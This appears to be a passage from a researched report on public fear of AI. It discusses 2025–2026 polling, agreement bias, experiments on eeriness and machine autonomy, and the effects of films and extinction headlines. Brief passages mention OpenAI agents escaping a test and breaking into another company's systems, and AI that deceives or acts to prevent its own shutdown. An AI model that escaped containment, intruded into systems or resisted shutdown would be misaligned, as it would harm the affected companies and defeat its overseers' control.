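| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Extinction is likely (registered voters) | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Destruction is almost certain | 17% |

Fewer people choose answers that express stronger belief or concern. People can agree that something "could" happen if they think it is merely possible, and they can easily say they are "somewhat concerned" about nearly anything unpleasant. When answers of similar strength are compared, the three polls from autumn 2026 give similar results, at 38, 37 and 33 per cent. About a third of Americans therefore seem to take the danger very seriously, and roughly another third are uneasy about it but don't think it probable.

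The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a YouGov survey from March 2025 in which 37 per cent were concerned that AI could end the human race, half of Quinnipiac's total for a similar question. A lot of alarming news came in the eighteen months between the two polls, which may explain part of the difference.

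People may also not be judging extinction separately from everything else about AI. If they were, fewer would probably be very concerned about human survival than about AI in general. But when Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about AI in general in March 2026, 38 per cent were very concerned and 42 per cent somewhat concerned, and six months later the same share, 38 per cent, were very concerned about human survival. Many respondents may simply have reported how they feel about AI.

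### Agreeing with opposite statements

The Yahoo/YouGov poll asked people how likely they thought each of five statements was. The shares who answered "somewhat" or "very" likely were:

- AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence: 61 per cent;
- AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can: 64 per cent;
- AI will become advanced enough to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change: 60 per cent;
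- AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it: 63 per cent;
- AI will destroy humanity: 53 per cent.

The first and fourth are hard to believe together, but at least 24 per cent of Americans called both likely, because 61 per cent called the first likely and 63 per cent called the fourth likely, which adds up to 124 per cent. The overlap could be as high as 61 per cent. If both results were too high by the full margin of error, 3.1 points, the minimum would still be about 18 per cent.

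Some of these people may have a consistent view. A machine could escape control without being cleverer than people, as a computer virus can. Someone who takes "somewhat likely" to mean "it might well happen" can also say it of two outcomes that exclude each other, as a football fan might before a match between equal teams. But all five statements, both hopeful and frightening, won a majority, which suggests another cause. People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, especially if they have not thought about it before. Pollsters call this acquiescence, or agreement bias.

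Eom and colleagues' survey allows a rough estimate of the bias towards agreeing because it includes a statement and its opposite. In the survey, 45 per cent agreed that AI will make life better for the average person. If people were consistent, about as many should have disagreed that it will make life worse, but only 35 per cent did. Similarly, 35 per cent agreed that it will make life worse, but only 26 per cent disagreed that it will make life better. Agreement was about ten points higher each time. This may overstate the bias, since AI could make life better in some ways and worse in others. Still, a ten-point bias would be enough to turn the 53 per cent who expect AI to destroy humanity into a minority.

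A question can also put an idea into people's heads. Somebody who has never considered whether AI might end civilisation has to form a view in a few seconds, based mainly on the pollster's wording. Pollsters reduce both problems by making people choose between opposed statements. Anthropic's survey had nearly 52,000 respondents, so its random error is under half a percentage point, but a large sample does not reduce the bias from a leading question.

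### What a sponsor can do

Survey sponsors usually choose the questions and decide which results to publicise. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, published a survey of 2,000 US adults in October 2025. According to the institute, 64 per cent wanted no superhuman AI ever, or none until it is proven safe and controllable.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the firm that ran the survey, includes the text respondents read before answering. The text described superhuman AI as far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and able to "outmaneuver human organizations" and improve itself. It said many researchers believe that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and it mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Respondents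 who had never heard of superhuman AI therefore answered after reading a fairly dramatic description of it.

Respondents then rated possible reasons for and against building such systems. Sixty-six per cent said human extinction was a good reason not to build them, and the institute presented it as one of the top reasons. Respondents could say this without expecting extinction, because even a small chance of it is a good reason for caution. Between 61 and 66 per cent called each of the other five risks a good reason, including the transformation of society and its values. These dangers are so unequal that the similar scores look more like a general attitude to AI than six separate judgements. Strangely, 23 per cent called extinction a bad reason not to build superhuman AI. Some of them may have thought they were rating extinction itself.

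Support for a pause varies with the format of the question. In the institute's survey, people rated each policy on its own, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. Politico's poll asked people to choose between pausing and continuing development, and 48 per cent chose to pause while 31 per cent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent chose to stop until someone can evaluate the systems' safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. The Politico and Quinnipiac polls came later, after public warnings from AI companies' own leaders, which should have raised support for a pause if anything. The institute's format also let people support several policies at once. Since 73 per cent backed "slow, heavily regulated" development, at least 37 per cent backed both that and an immediate pause, which are compatible only if one follows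 the other.

To its credit, the survey also asked about benefits, and 67 per cent called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to build superhuman AI. Polling outside the sponsor's survey also found public support for regulation. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows them down.

In a 2023 survey by the AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI, an even larger share, 86 per cent of voters, believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. That wording makes it easy to agree, since it would be difficult to deny the same about electricity. AI companies pay for surveys as well. When Anthropic asked about people's biggest hopes for AI, curing diseases came first, chosen by 48 per cent. But Anthropic also published the finding that only 15 per cent trust AI companies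 to make the right decisions about AI, which makes it less likely that the company hid bad news.

### Fear in other countries

In June 2026 the British research firm Public First published a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. This is far more than the 6 per cent of American voters who put AI in their top two issues, but people in the Public First survey could name more than two concerns. Common fears included job losses, misuse and loss of control, and many people described AI that "takes control".

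The countries differed over whether AI would make society better or worse. The United States and Canada were the most negative on balance, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media links the optimism to hopes of economic growth and the pessimism to fears for office and entry-level jobs. This is plausible, because a country with few office jobs has fewer for AI to take. But the countries also differ in age, religion and news coverage, among other things, and a ranking of 15 countries cannot show which of these differences explain the attitudes.

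Sampling makes such comparisons less certain. Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries for Google. Most people in Canada or South Korea are online, but an online sample in India is likely to be younger, richer and more urban than the population as a whole. If such people are more hopeful about technology, the method exaggerates the gap between rich and poor countries.

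In Russia, the pollster Russian Field asked 1,800 adults online in early November 2026 whether fears that AI could escape human control are justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reports that 18 per cent called them definitely justified, 41 per cent somewhat justified and 31 per cent exaggerated. The newspaper rounds the first two up to "over 60 per cent", though they add up to 59. That is close to the 63 per cent of Americans who told YouGov that AI would probably become uncontrollable. The Russian result is arguably more reliable, because the question offered both views and respondents could not simply agree with a statement.

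### Age, gender and party

Younger Americans worry more than older ones about what AI does to society. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of adults under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. AP-NORC found that 70 per cent of under-30s and 60 per cent of people aged 60 and over thought AI was developing too fast (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Eom and colleagues found that the share who saw a high risk to society fell steadily with age, from 57 per cent of those aged 18 to 25 to 44 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

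In Russia, by contrast, older people were more likely to call fears of uncontrollable AI justified, with 68 per cent of those aged 60 and over saying so against 49 per cent of those under 30. The difference may come partly from the questions, since the American ones were about AI's pace and its effects on society while the Russian one was about loss of control. American results also vary. YouGov found in May that people under 45 were somewhat more likely than older people to think AI was moving at the right pace, and CBS found that views did not closely follow age.

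Women are a little more worried than men. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 51 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men saw a high risk to society. The difference is larger among enthusiasts. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 16 per cent wanted superhuman AI under normal business conditions or as fast as possible, and two-thirds of them were men.

The gap between the parties depends heavily on the question.

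| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of more inequality (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026) | 66% | 36% |
| AI develops too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026) | 40% | 24% |
| AI advances too quickly (YouGov, May–June 2026) | 71% | 66% |
| High risk to society (Eom and colleagues, October 2025) | 49% | 47% |

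The parties disagree about inequality whatever its cause, so the gap in the first row may have little to do with AI. The gaps in the other rows are harder to explain. The gaps are wider in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and some Republicans may have adopted his view. But the questions also differ, and in Politico's September poll 17 per cent on each side thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity.

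### Do people who use AI fear it less?

In the Anthropic survey, 54 per cent of people who use AI daily at work worried about job losses, compared with 70 per cent of those who don't use it at all. YouGov found in March that 62 per cent of people who had seen AI but never used it expected it to have negative effects on society, compared with 47 per cent overall. Anthropic suggests that people become less worried as they use AI because they learn what it cannot do.

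The figures fit the opposite explanation, that worried people avoid AI, just as well. If 620 of 1,000 people worry about jobs, and 40 per cent of the worried and 56 per cent of the unworried use AI, there are 248 worried users and about 213 unworried ones. Then 54 per cent of users and 69 per cent of non-users worry. These percentages almost exactly match the survey's, even though in this example using AI has changed nobody's mind.

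A third factor could also produce the pattern. YouGov (2026) found in July that Republicans use AI more than Democrats and expect better effects from it, so part of the difference between users and non-users may be a difference between parties. Occupation could work the same way, since someone whose employer provides AI as an aid has less to fear than someone whose employer plans to replace them. The idea that using AI calms people also looks incomplete at best when age is considered. Voters under 30 are three times as likely as those aged 65 and over to use AI at least monthly, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, yet they are the more worried group in most American polls. To find out whether use reduces fear, researchers would have to give AI tools to a random half of a group of non-users and compare the two halves some months later.

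Knowledge of AI, unlike use of it, seems to go with more fear. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 79 per cent of people who scored high on knowledge of AI called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, against 48 per cent of low scorers. But the knowledge test counted it as correct to believe that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who believes both is likely to be worried about AI, so the test itself created part of the correlation. Among people who described themselves as advanced or expert in AI, 46 per cent were open to unrestricted development, an unusually high share. Many of them probably work with AI, and it is hard to tell whether they know more about the danger or have more to gain from ignoring it.

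## Why does a human-like machine frighten people?

Surveys rarely show why people fear AI, so psychologists change one feature of a machine, such as its face or its obedience, and measure how people react. Their experiments suggest that people find a machine eerie when it seems to have feelings, and threatening when it can refuse orders. But people also fear AI in jobs such as judge or care worker, partly because they think it isn't human enough. Most of the experiments used robots or short written descriptions, and some of the reactions were mild.

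### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more human-like, but only up to a point. A robot that looks almost human gives people an eerie feeling. If engineers make it even more human-like, people start to like it again. Mori called the dip on a graph of liking against human likeness the "uncanny valley". A toy robot with big eyes would sit before the valley, and an android whose smile comes a moment too late would sit at the bottom.

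The evidence for an uncanny valley is mixed. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, which combines 49 studies covering 3,556 participants, describes earlier findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that a robot can look nearly human but move or sound far from human, so it has no single position on Mori's graph.

Researchers also disagree about why almost-human robots seem eerie. Some think the robots remind people of death. Others think people are so practised at reading faces that they notice when something is slightly wrong. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021) compared the predictions of nine types of theory with the ratings of 136 people, who judged ten kinds of stimuli for eeriness and coldness. The results supported a theory based on configural processing, which means perceiving how the parts of a face or object are arranged instead of seeing each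 part separately. Figures modelled on animals can also be eerie, as Diel and MacDorman point out, so the feeling can't depend entirely on a threat to what makes humans special.

### Machines that seem to feel

A human-like face may also disturb people because it suggests a mind behind it. Research on mind perception, which began with *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), separates two things people look for in a mind. Agency is the capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control, and experience is the capacity to feel and sense. People usually think a robot has some agency but hardly any experience.

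In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) tested whether machines unsettle people by seeming able to act independently or by seeming able to feel. In the first experiment, 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar, which showed either its human-like face or only the wiring and electrical parts at its back. In the second, 45 people read about a supercomputer that was simply powerful, could plan and act independently, or could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. The third reversed the idea by showing 44 people a picture of a man described as normal, unable to plan, or unable to feel.

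Participants rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

| What participants saw or read about | Average unease |
|---|---|
| Kaspar from behind | 1.32 |
| Kaspar's face | 1.77 |
| A powerful computer | 1.22 |
| A computer that plans and acts | 1.36 |
| A computer that feels | 3.27 |
| A normal man | 1.88 |
| A man who cannot plan | 1.98 |
| A man who cannot feel | 2.88 |

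Seeing Kaspar's face rather than its back made people think the robot was more capable of feeling pain and fear, but no more capable of planning. The supercomputer had no face, so a strange appearance cannot explain why people found the version that was said to have feelings unsettling. The third experiment suggests that people become uneasy when a machine seems to feel or a human seems not to, because they expect the opposite.

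The results are less dramatic than the theory. Kaspar's face scored below 2 on a five-point scale, so the average participant was barely disturbed. The supercomputer caused a much stronger reaction, but only about 15 people read each description, and the wording may have exaggerated the difference. A computer described as feeling hunger and fear sounds as if it might do something desperate, while the computer with agency was described as having "self-control". A fairer test would add a computer that feels only contentment, and one that can plan but lacks self-control. Gray and Wegner say that their examples were few and that the uncanny valley probably has several causes. Monkeys seem to experience it too, which a theory about human ideas of the mind can't easily explain.

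Later research has often found the same pattern, according to *Mind Reading Machines* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2024), but the pattern may not hold when the machine can read human minds. In the paper's two experiments, 335 and 536 people read about robots that could detect human thoughts or human emotions. They found the robots that detected thoughts eerier. One plausible reason is that people are used to others reading emotions from their faces but expect their thoughts to stay private. If so, the unease has more to do with privacy than with whether the robot has a mind of its own.

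### Threats to jobs and to human uniqueness

A waxwork can be eerie without seeming dangerous. Psychologists who study hostility between groups of people distinguish two kinds of perceived danger, and some now apply the distinction to machines. Realistic threats are dangers to jobs, safety or resources, while symbolic threats are dangers to identity, values or human uniqueness. A translator who loses clients to AI faces a realistic threat, but a poet with a secure income may feel only a symbolic one when a machine writes a good poem.

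*Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) examined how a robot's autonomy affects two kinds of perceived threat: realistic threats to jobs, safety and resources, and identity threats to human distinctiveness. Participants in the United States watched a video of robots doing various tasks. Some were told that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Those told the robots were autonomous saw robots as a greater threat of both kinds, had more negative attitudes to them and were more opposed to robotics research. Realistic threat often explained these attitudes better than identity threat did, which fits polls in which Americans put jobs and hacking near the top of their worries.

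The video changed people's views of robots in general, not only the ones they had seen. If people react to AI the same way, news about one disobedient system could damage the reputation of many obedient ones.

These results seem to conflict with Gray and Wegner's, whose planning computer disturbed hardly anyone. But their computer had self-control, and nothing in its description suggested that it would disobey. People may be comfortable with a machine that plans well as long as it plans on their behalf. The two studies also measured different reactions, and a disobedient robot could seem dangerous without seeming creepy.

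Even disobedience does not always make people distrust a robot. *The influence of robot autonomy on sense of control and trust* describes experiments in which participants chose a box for a robot to collect, and each box was worth some points. Some robots could ignore the choice. Participants generally trusted a robot more if its disobedience got them a better result than if it made no difference, though not when the robot was unreliable at preventing losses. Their trust was unrelated to how much control they felt they had. People could be relaxed about control because only points were at stake, and they might react differently to a robot that ignored them in an operating theatre.

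Symbolic threat, by contrast, can come from a robot's appearance alone. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten start from research showing that people like their own group to be distinct from others. They argue that a robot that looks too much like a person blurs the boundary between humans and machines, which makes people worry about its effect on humans as a group. On this account, a harmless android could cause more concern among people outside a factory than a machine that replaces a hundred workers inside it.

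### Dread and unfamiliarity

People also fear technologies that nobody could mistake for a person, such as nuclear power. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards, and found that two groups of qualities shaped how risky a hazard seemed. The first, which they called dread, covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, could kill many people at once and affect people who never agreed to the risk. The second, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe and poorly understood. Death rates alone did not explain people's judgements. Car accidents, for example, kill people every day, but they are familiar and usually kill only a few at a time, and drivers feel in control.

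A superintelligence that escaped human control would be an extreme risk because it could cause a catastrophe and nobody could see what it was planning. A spelling checker poses neither problem, although it may use similar technology. Someone can therefore use an AI tool calmly every day and still dread where AI is heading. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review (Jo, 2026), also connects fear of AI with uncertainty and a reduced sense of control.

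If this account is right, using AI should reduce unfamiliarity but not necessarily dread. That would help explain why Americans under 30 use AI more than older people yet worry more about it in most polls. It can't be the whole explanation, because younger people also have more working years ahead of them and so more to lose if AI takes over jobs.

### When AI is not human enough

The theories about eeriness and uniqueness concern machines that are too much like people. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) describe nearly the opposite problem in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*. They surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in six jobs: doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist.

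Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good person in each job should be. They then rated how much of each trait AI could have "at its full potential", and finally how afraid they were of AI doing each job.

The model behind the study counts the traits on which AI meets a job's requirement. Suppose someone thinks that a doctor should score 90 for competence and 80 for warmth, and that AI could reach 95 and 40. AI then meets the requirement for competence but not for warmth. The count across all eight traits ranges from 0 to 8, and fear should fall as the count rises. This measure is crude because it treats a narrow miss the same as a wide one.

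Fear fell by only about one point out of 100 for each matched trait, so someone who thought AI met all eight requirements would be about eight points less afraid than someone who thought it met none. Dong and colleagues then repeated the analysis using averages for each job in each country, and the model did much better.

| What predicts fear | Variation explained among individuals | Variation explained among national averages |
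|---|---|---|
| Number of traits on which AI meets the job's requirements | 0.4% | 40% |
| The job's requirements alone | 0.1% | 28.5% |
| AI's perceived potential alone | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Averaging removes much of the difference between anxious and calm people, and between people who tend to give high ratings and those who tend to give low ones. The model is therefore more useful for predicting which jobs a country will worry about than for explaining why one person there is more afraid than another. The 40 per cent figure also overstates how much matching explains, because part of it comes from general differences between the jobs. Once the researchers allowed for these, matching explained 15 per cent.

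The table also suggests that the fear depends less on people's opinion of AI than on what they think the job requires. Their views of AI's potential barely predicted fear on their own, while the job's requirements predicted a good deal of it. The number of matches between the two still predicted fear after Dong and colleagues accounted for both, so comparing AI with the job does improve the prediction.

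Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at over 64 points, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at under 53. Japan's low score fits the idea that its friendly fictional robots have made people less afraid, but Turkey's and China's scores were low too. The researchers found no significant links between fear and national wealth, religiosity or several measures of culture. India's high score is surprising because Indians were among the most optimistic people in Public First's survey of 15 countries, but someone can expect AI to be good for society and still not want it to decide a court case. In every country, more than half of the participants overestimated how afraid their compatriots were.

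AI judges ranked first or second for fear in all 20 countries, while AI journalists ranked last or second to last in 17. The model usually underestimated fear of AI judges, so something other than the eight traits must matter. Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* suggests that people can decide what to do with a journalist's information but have little choice about a judge's decision. The survey did not test this explanation, but it fits research on dread, in which people fear a risk more when they cannot refuse it.

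The same person can find one machine too human and another not human enough. A patient may want a kind doctor and still be disturbed by a computer that feels fear. This may be because people distinguish warm behavior from feelings, and a machine could behave warmly without feeling anything. Sincerity is harder to separate from feeling, because a doctor who only pretends to care is not sincere. Researchers could test this by describing two AI doctors that behave identically, one with feelings and one without, and asking people which they prefer.

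### Would a machine with feelings be more dangerous?

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers on their beliefs about AI and feelings. It defines subjective experience as having a point of view from which a being sees and hears things and feels pleasure or pain.

| Belief about AI with subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
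|---|---|---|
| Probability that it existed in 2024 (median) | 5% | 1% |
| Probability that it will exist by 2034 (median) | 30% | 25% |
| Probability that it will exist by 2100 (median) | 60% | 70% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it | 59% agree, 14% disagree | 46% agree, 25% disagree |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% agree, 31% disagree | 17% agree, 59% disagree |

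Most of the public thought a machine with feelings would be more dangerous, as the supercomputer experiment suggested they would. The 45-point gap is too large for agreement bias to be the main cause. Most also doubted that any such machine existed. The prospect of machines with feelings can therefore explain some of the fear of future AI, but probably not much of the fear of the systems people were using in 2024.

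The survey also suggests that the fear of AI judges is harder to relieve. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a judge or therapist at a human level, while most researchers did not. Someone who holds both majority views among the public would consider an AI judge unfit for the job if it lacked feelings and more dangerous if it had them. Better engineering would not satisfy them, but keeping a human judge in charge might.

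People could think that feelings make AI dangerous because a system that suffers might want revenge, like Frankenstein's creature, or might fight to avoid being switched off. But such a system might also understand why suffering matters. Neither group agreed on whether AI with feelings would treat people more morally. Bostrom's paperclip maker has no feelings and is still dangerous, so the absence of feelings is less reassuring than many people seem to think.

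### The people behind the machine

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who study the ethics of computing, think much of the fear comes from confusion. As Jo summarises their argument, people focus on the AI system and forget the humans involved, and they misunderstand both what "autonomy" means in a computer and how technology develops.

A loan decision illustrates the first two mistakes. When a program rejects an application, the customer may feel that a machine has judged them. But a bank bought the program, its managers decided how much risk to accept, and its staff could review the case. Engineers may call the program autonomous because it runs without someone approving every step, while the customer may take the word to mean that it chooses its own aims, as people do. The third mistake is to imagine that AI advances by itself, when at each stage somebody has to pay for it, build it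 and decide to use it.

This argument works well against stories in which a computer becomes conscious and turns on its makers, but it is less convincing as an account of public opinion. When Quinnipiac made Americans choose, just over half were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting autonomously, so most people were evidently aware of the role humans play. Thinking about that role may not calm people either, since few Americans trust AI companies to make the right decisions.

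AI agents now take many steps without a person checking each one, which also makes the argument about autonomy harder to sustain. OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Johnson and Verdicchio would be right to hold people responsible for this, because people built the agents, designed the test and chose to run it. But people can be responsible for a system without controlling it, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite even if the dog has slipped its lead. Someone can therefore fear an AI agent without being confused about who is responsible for it.

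### Do these effects apply to chatbots?

Most of this research is about robots, imaginary computers or AI in general. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI from 2011 to 2025. Sixteen were about generative AI, which includes chatbots, and almost none of the empirical studies covered human-level AI. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys, and only 12 per cent used survey experiments, which are better at identifying causes. How well these findings explain fear of today's language models therefore depends mostly on which features the models share with the machines in the experiments.

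Mori's original valley seems the least likely to apply to a typed conversation, which has no face or movement to look wrong. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked real people, so in a sense it had reached the far side of the valley. But the interrogators did not know which player was the machine, and someone who learns that weeks of friendly messages came from a program may find that very eerie. Chatbots with animated faces and voices could also bring back the original problem.

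Mind perception should matter more, since a chatbot can talk about its feelings at length. Gray and Wegner suggested in 2012 that a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions might be unnerving. But research cited by Dong and colleagues found that people prefer AI systems that show warmth to ones that show competence. Users may take a chatbot's sympathy as politeness, like a shop assistant's smile, without concluding that the chatbot feels anything. A chatbot that pleaded not to be switched off would be closer to the frightened supercomputer.

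Claims that a chatbot has feelings do not always alarm people. Dreksler and colleagues recall that in 2022 a Google engineer said a language model had developed subjective experience. Some critics called the claim premature, and others complained that it distracted from more urgent risks of AI. These public comments do not measure how ordinary users felt, but they show that people can respond to such a claim with more scepticism than fear.

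The findings on autonomy probably apply most directly to AI agents, which can act on a user's computer and sometimes do things nobody asked for. Merely being told that the robots in the video by Złotowski and colleagues could disregard commands made people more hostile to robots in general. The box game suggests that the result of the disobedience also matters. An agent that ignores an instruction and saves its user's files may earn more trust than one whose disobedience achieves nothing, but an agent that deletes the files is unlikely to earn that trust.

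## Do films, news and experts' warnings cause the fear?

Films, news stories and expert warnings all affect how people think about AI, but none of them seems to account for much of the fear. Films mainly give people images for describing the danger. Headlines about extinction make readers slightly more worried about it, at least for a short time. The warnings of September 2026 barely changed national poll results, although the polls could have missed a small effect.

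### Films and television

Several surveys found that people more familiar with science fiction were more positive about robots or AI, the opposite of what we would expect if science fiction made people afraid. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen. Half of the films, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, showed robots in a mostly bad light. People who had seen more of the twelve had more positive attitudes to robots, though the link was modest, with the number of films accounting for about 8 per cent of the differences in attitude. Mental Floss' *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds* reports that people who could name more robot films felt better about robots, whatever the robots in the films were like. According to the University of Delaware,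 67 per cent of frequent science fiction viewers in a US survey from March 2020 wanted more to be done to develop AI, compared with 55 per cent of people who never watched science fiction.

These results don't show that robot films calm people, because viewers choose what they watch. Riek and colleagues point out that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology. Worried people may also seek out films about AI. Someone who fears for her job may pick *Ex Machina* over a comedy because its subject is already on her mind, or because she finds its plot more believable than other people do. She would then appear in a survey as a frightened viewer, even though the film didn't cause her fear. These two kinds of choice bias the results in opposite directions, so a survey could find no link even if films do affect fear. Among about 1,500 Americans surveyed in 2015,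 those who watched more science fiction and fantasy were slightly more afraid of robots and AI, but viewing accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the differences in fear.

Interviewing the same people twice partly solves the problem, because researchers can account for what each person thought at the start. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues did this in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), using the survey behind the Delaware figures. They interviewed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. The amount of science fiction people watched did not by itself predict whether their support for AI rose or fell. More viewing went with growing support among people who followed technology news closely, and with shrinking support among people who often talked about technology with family and friends. These combinations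 explained less than 1 per cent of the differences in later attitudes, so they are a weak basis for any theory.

In an experiment described in Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition overall, and neither did asking about science fiction films first. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed than others, though, and the film questions increased their opposition further. Being reminded of a film is a much weaker experience than watching it, so the experiment mostly tests whether campaigners can frighten people by their choice of words.

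Pictures may affect people's opinions of AI more when the accompanying text has the same message. In an earlier experiment that Brewer and colleagues describe, support for AI was lowest among people who saw a picture of a menacing machine, such as Skynet, with a text about AI getting out of control, and highest among those who saw a helpful robot with a text about progress.

Films have a clearer influence on what people imagine. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and asked separately what they expected to happen. The students described the bad futures vividly and often referred to films. About a third used a title as shorthand for a whole scenario, such as the student who answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good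 futures were short and vague, with better hospitals and schools but little story. Most students did not treat the films as predictions, though they thought milder versions of the same problems could be real. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so people evidently pick up these images without being fans.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). Those who thought entertainment shows AI realistically were more likely to picture apocalyptic robots or emotional partners than AI that takes jobs or watches people. Films may have given them these expectations, or they may find films like *The Terminator* realistic because they already expected a robot uprising.

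When Brewer and colleagues asked people what first came to mind about AI, 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, and fewer than 2 per cent mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet. No survey can show whether people who have no film in mind would be less afraid if the films did not exist, because almost everyone has grown up with them.

### Headlines about extinction

News is a more likely cause of fear than fiction because people expect it to be true, but in 2020 it seems to have made Americans slightly more supportive of AI. Brewer and colleagues found that 55 per cent of the coverage presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a danger that could get out of control. Over the six months, people who followed technology news nearly every day became more supportive than people who rarely followed it, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Brewer and colleagues think audiences gradually move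 towards the message they hear most often, so mostly alarming coverage should reduce support. However, they measured interest in technology news in general, not what each person read.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effects of alarming headlines in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant saw either five headlines with their opening lines or no headlines. One group read only about existential risks, another only about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

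Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read none.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of the headlines | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
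| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The last column matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if headlines had no effect, so the correction applies a stricter threshold.

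Reading about extinction raised people's estimate of AI's destructive power by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Many commentators had feared that it would also make people care less about harms that are already happening, which Hoes and Gilardi call the "distraction hypothesis". Six of the seven estimates for present harms went up, so the headlines may have made people slightly more worried about AI in general. The seventh fell by 0.42 in May, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. That drop only just missed the corrected threshold, but the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. "No consistent evidence of distraction" is therefore a fairer summary than the paper's title. Participants also thought that present harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them.

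An experiment with five headlines in one sitting can't measure the effect of years of coverage. The effect of the headlines may also fade quickly, as most of the AI's effect on political attitudes did in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments. On the other hand, nearly everyone had seen frightening headlines before the experiment started, so five more could add only a little to whatever effect the earlier ones had.

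Institutions could still be distracted. A survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, but a parliament has limited time and a research funder has limited money. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes this distinction. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented harms. The review treats the effects on funding and regulation as an open question, which an experiment on individual readers cannot settle.

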